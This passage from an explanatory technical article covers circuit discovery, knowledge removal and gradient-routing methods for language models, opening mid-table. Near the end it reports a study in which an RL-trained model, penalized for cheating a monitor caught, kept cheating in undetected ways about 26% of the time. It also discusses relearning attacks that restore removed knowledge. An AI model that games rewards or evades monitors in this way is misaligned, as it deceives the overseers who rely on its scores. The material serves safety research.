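| Changing only the applicant's gender changes 3% of decisions | Yes, because the test uses the whole model |
| Switching off these heads stopped the behaviour on the test inputs | Yes, as a report of what happened on those inputs |
| This circuit can do the task alone under this test | Yes, because a second circuit can pass without making the first one fail |
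| This circuit is how the model does the task | No, because a rival may do it too |
| The model ignores gender, because this circuit does | No, because another circuit may use it |
| The early layers determine the output | Only if the good circuits agree on it |

Annex IV requires some information of the first kind, including the system's accuracy for specific groups of people and its potentially discriminatory impacts. A provider can document these without making any claim about circuits.

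Output tests cover only the inputs that auditors think to try, so there is good reason to look inside the model too. A circuit can suggest inputs to try even when auditors dispute it. If one auditor's circuit seems to use an applicant's postcode, both auditors can change only the postcode and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the model is sensitive to the postcode, even if the second auditor's circuit doesn't use it.

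## Acting when several explanations remain

An auditor can report that several explanations passed the same test, but an engineer still has to decide what to change. The engineer can apply stricter tests until fewer circuits remain, or make a change that works whichever circuit the model uses. The engineer can also drop any claim about location and judge the change by its results. Before training a model, a developer can also decide where the knowledge will go.

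### Narrowing the list

Three requirements each rule out a different kind of circuit:

| Requirement | Rules out | Can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Match the model's probabilities for every word | Circuits that get the answer right and little else | IOI circuits that share only a third of their edges |
| Work on other kinds of input | Circuits that rely on a quirk of the sample | Circuits that differ only in interchangeable parts |
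| Be a removal set as well as a sufficient set | Circuits whose work other parts can take over | Circuits that share a few critical edges |

These tests rule out some published circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on harmless inputs. They also cite Shi and colleagues, who found that year that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

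But a circuit can pass both tests without being unique, as the two least similar IOI circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* do.

Choosing the smallest circuit often fails to break such ties, although some benchmarks, including MIB, reward circuits that perform well with few components. In the earlier four-component example, all three minimal circuits had two components. The choice can also depend on the required accuracy. The three-edge IOI circuit is the smallest to qualify if the analyst requires 85% accuracy but fails at 90%, and it may not reflect how the full model solves the task anyway. A small circuit is easier to read, but that doesn't make it a more accurate description of the model.

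Narrowing the list can even be harmful when the goal is removal, because a circuit that the analyst rules out is still in the model. A circuit that produces a dangerous answer but gets the probabilities of most other words wrong fails the first requirement in the table, yet it can still produce that answer after the engineer deletes the circuits that stayed on the list.

### Acting on every known circuit

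Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping the edges that most runs select. This method described their copying task well, but it can fail badly as a guide to deletion. Suppose each search randomly keeps one of the three interchangeable copying heads from the earlier example. Each head then appears in about a third of the runs, so a majority vote discards all three, even though the engineer has to disable them all.

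Deleting everything that any search found avoids this mistake but removes far more of the model. The 20 IOI circuits found with the overlap penalty together cover about 23% of the edges in GPT-2 small.

A hitting set, which contains at least one component of every known circuit, is usually much smaller, but it guarantees nothing about circuits that nobody has found. Suppose a behaviour has three sufficient sets, {a, b}, {a, c} and {d, e}, and the search has found only the first two. Removing component a lowers accuracy on other tasks by 2 points, b by 2, c by 1, d by 6 and e by 3. For simplicity, these losses are additive.

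| Removed | Accuracy lost on other tasks | Sufficient sets left | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | {d, e} | Survives |
| a, b, c | 5 | {d, e} | Survives |
| a, e | 5 | None | Stops |
| a, d | 8 | None | Stops |
| a, b, c, d, e | 14 | None | Stops |

Removing a breaks both known circuits, but the behaviour survives. If the engineer then deletes both circuits completely, the damage rises from 2 points to 5 and the behaviour still survives. If a second search finds {d, e}, the engineer could stop the behaviour by removing a and e, which also does 5 points of damage.

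Deleting more components at random is a poor substitute for that second search. To have a 95% chance of hitting an unknown circuit of two components, an engineer would have to delete about 78% of all components. For a circuit that needs ten components, the engineer would have to delete about 26%, because a larger circuit can be broken in more places. Deleting even 26% would probably ruin a language model. It makes more sense to remove a small hitting set, check the full model, and search again if the behaviour persists.

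### Deciding the location before training

Ordinary training lets every example change every weight, so knowledge of one subject can end up anywhere. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method, also called gradient routing, that restricts which weights each example can change. The method is appealing because the developer would know which weights to delete, as the LACUNA researchers did when their oracle removed planted personal data with little damage.

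During training, a network passes an error signal backwards from its output to work out how each weight should change. Gradient routing multiplies that signal by a number that depends on the example. For a layer with output a and a mask m, the routed output is

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the error signal. The sum always equals a, so the mask affects only learning, not the model's prediction. Where m is 1, the example trains the weights behind that output as usual, and where m is 0, it doesn't.

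Cloud and colleagues used this to make knowledge removable. They added neurons to a model, routed the unwanted material to them during training, then deleted those neurons and briefly retrained the model to repair the damage. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the damage was not limited to virology. Cloud and colleagues then trained the model briefly on ordinary text and two virology examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The virology knowledge was therefore at least partly confined to the chosen neurons, though training on two examples is a weak test of whether the model can relearn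 it.

#### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

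The researchers ran articles labelled as biology through the whole model but used them to update only the reserved parts. They switched the reserved parts off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without those parts. They trained the whole model normally on the rest of the text. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

They compared this with leaving text out of the training data. A weak filter dropped the biology articles, and a strict filter also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to do equally well on each subject. Higher figures are better for biology and worse for the other subjects.

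| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept more of the related sciences than the strict filter did. The 5% penalty on general knowledge looks small, but the 38% penalty on related sciences would matter to anyone who wants the model to help with medicine. The filters' scores on general knowledge are negative because the computation saved by filtering went into training on more general text.

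Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on a mixture that was half biology. The model treated with RMU returned to the untreated model's loss on biology in 50 steps. The model trained with the weak filter took 325 steps, and the models trained with SGTM and the strict filter each took 350. Among models with equal general ability, the SGTM model took about as long as the weak-filter model, but its biology loss fell faster at first. The researchers suggest that SGTM erased some of the knowledge only superficially.

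A developer might also want to keep the complete model for trusted users and release the reduced one. The version in the table is unsuitable for this because it had learned little biology even before the deletion, when its compute penalty was already 85%. Looser masking reduced that penalty to 30%, and deletion then raised it to 88%. There seems to be a trade-off between teaching a model a subject well and keeping the subject removable.

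#### Larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive subject its own small module beside the main MLP block. Text on virology, for example, always trained the virology module but trained the rest of the network only some of the time. The developer can then switch any combination of modules on or off.

Roland and colleagues switched off modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity in a model with 800 million parameters, and got about the same results as training separate models on filtered data. This took a fifth as much training, because one run replaced five. The results were also similar to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though they trained each model with 2 billion or more parameters only once.

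They tested relearning with about half a million tokens of the removed material, and say that an attacker with much more could partly teach it even to a model trained on data that excluded it. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation.

### When the labels are wrong

Routing needs labels marking which text is sensitive, and some of them will be missing. When a filter misses sensitive text, the model learns from it normally. Routing may still work in this case because of what Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved part of the network. Those features then help with similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so it tends to learn less of the same thing.

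In one test, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, that dimension was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish when a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. This leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. Filtering out the labelled Spanish before training always has 100% leakage by this measure, because the model still learns from all the unlabelled Spanish.

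This is strong evidence of absorption, but two languages are unusually easy to tell apart. Biology and medicine share vocabulary and facts, so the rest of the network is more likely to learn some biology anyway.

Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels on more realistic subjects. With half of the labels missing, the restricted model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. For filtered models, the figure was 85%. Routing clearly removed more skill than filtering, but a lot remained. Some of what remained is probably general English, which helps a model predict text on any subject.

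Labels can also wrongly flag harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Filtering with it discards over 8% of the training data. Routing doesn't fully solve this problem, because much of what the model learns from wrongly flagged text goes into the part the developer later deletes. When the researchers varied both kinds of error in the Spanish experiment, routing removed more Spanish than filtering whenever the classifier missed some of it. When the classifier caught all of it, filtering removed Spanish just as well. Filtering usually preserved English better.

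### Making millions of documents removable

A separate module for each subject is practical for five subjects, but not for every author who might ask a company to remove a book. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model in which each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles has its own removable part. Each MLP layer has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. The article's title determines a random set of 100 neurons from the pool, called the article's *sink*, and these are the only pool neurons active when the model trains on that article.

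No one specifies where the model should store each fact. Training on a fact that appears in only one article updates both the shared neurons and the sink, but every other article also updates the shared neurons. The sink has far less interference, so it learns the fact first and leaves little for the shared neurons to learn. A fact that appears in many articles accumulates in the shared neurons.

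To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues switched off its sink and used the sink of the most similar article instead. The model lost most facts that appeared only in the removed article and kept facts that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without the article. It still predicted some of the unique facts, but so did the retrained model, presumably from related knowledge. With gradient ascent and NPO, the model lost facts from related articles about as fast as the target facts.

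The seven Harry Potter books counted as one source in a second model of the same size. With the books' sink off, this model resembled one never trained on the books, both when the researchers searched for prompts to bring back the text and when they retrained it on part of the books. Retraining undid NPO within ten steps. The design did not visibly reduce general ability, with an average of 0.560 on four benchmarks against 0.555 for a standard model.

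These are the best removal results of any method here, but switching off a sink leaves its weights in place. Someone who had the model and knew how it assigns sinks could switch one back on. The alternative is to set a sink's neurons to zero permanently, but each neuron in the pool belongs to the sinks of about 75,000 articles. Zeroing one article's sink removes 1.25% of the pool, and zeroing the sinks of 100 articles would remove about 72% of it, along with a similar share of every other article's sink. Permanent deletion is therefore practical for only a few requests unless the pool is much larger.

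Ghosal and colleagues also found slight leakage into the shared neurons when sinks overlapped more. A bigger limitation is that a request has to match a source the developer defined before training. If a person's phone number appears on 20 websites, the shared neurons may well learn it, because the method is designed to put repeated facts there. The same goes for dangerous knowledge in many textbooks.

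### Fixing the concepts in advance

A developer can also fix the terms of the explanation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that has to pass its predictions through a list of concepts. After the last transformer layer, a concept module rewrites the model's internal state as

h = k + u + ε

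The first term, k, is a weighted sum of directions for known concepts, from a library of over 33,000 that the developers built and named before training. The second, u, is a similar sum for concepts the model learns during training, and ε is the remainder. The output scores are a linear function of h, so each concept's contribution to a word's score can be computed exactly.

Two training runs would still produce different weights, but the explanations of both models' outputs would use the same list of known concepts. This would remove the disagreement that arises when two sparse autoencoders find different features. Several circuits could still explain why a particular concept was active, because the layers that determine which concepts are active form an ordinary transformer.

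A concept's name can also be misleading even when its contribution is exact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. An auditor would measure the concept's effect correctly but miss part of what it represents. The paper's training procedure discourages concepts from carrying such extra information but can't rule it out.

In Steerling-8B, the concept module accounts for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the output scores. That figure includes the discovered concepts, which the developers did not name, so it overstates how much of a prediction people can read directly.

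The module makes up 4% of the model's parameters. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison can't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in other ways. In smaller experiments that compared models with and without the module, Madsen and colleagues found a small drop in performance that didn't grow with scale.

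An engineer can suppress a concept by pushing the model's internal state away from the concept's direction and lowering the scores of the words it makes more likely. Subtracting the concept's whole contribution has side effects. For the concept of academic publishing, it raised the scores of unrelated words such as "breakpoints", so the team's method leaves those scores unchanged. Like steering, suppressing a concept this way changes what the model writes but leaves the knowledge in its weights.

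### Judging the change by its results

The remaining option is to judge an edit by the model's behavior, without making any claim about location. The engineer states what the model should no longer do and what it should still do, then tests both. Two engineers who disagree about the circuit can run the same tests on their edits and choose the one that does better, even if neither explanation is right.

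If a model passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate on similar inputs is probably below 0.3%. That may be good enough for a minor fault, but a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million similar requests. The test gives no such limit for other kinds of input, including prompts that an attacker designs to make the model fail.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that a good result can be misleading. They used rewards to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a task where it could cheat in several ways, with a monitor that detected only one of them. When they penalized the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped doing it. A developer with only that monitor would have seen a perfect score, but the model cheated in another way about 26% of the time.

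Ward and colleagues then used gradient routing instead of a penalty. Attempts that the monitor flagged could change only a removable set of added neurons. Deleting these neurons after training reduced every kind of cheating to almost zero, including kinds that the monitor never detected. Without routing, deleting the same neurons left the model cheating about 22% of the time. Location therefore mattered here, but the researchers could show this only because they had a better test than the monitor.

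The choice of test can also reverse a ranking of removal methods and lead an engineer to choose the wrong one. When Cloud and colleagues labelled all the unwanted stories in a small model's training data, RMU looked like the best method immediately after removal. But retraining on 64 of the stories undid most of RMU's effect, and filtering the training data was the most durable method.

The usual tests can miss other failures. Shilov and colleagues expect that someone could restore a removed ability by putting the missing information in the prompt, as already happens with filtered models. They measured biology knowledge by how well their models predict text, because the models were too small for tests of dangerous abilities to be informative. A model that predicts biology text badly might still answer a few dangerous questions.

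Finally, the result holds only for the exact model the engineer tested. Ghosal and colleagues cite evidence that quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, can bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. The engineer should therefore test the version that people will use, and retest it after every change to its weights.
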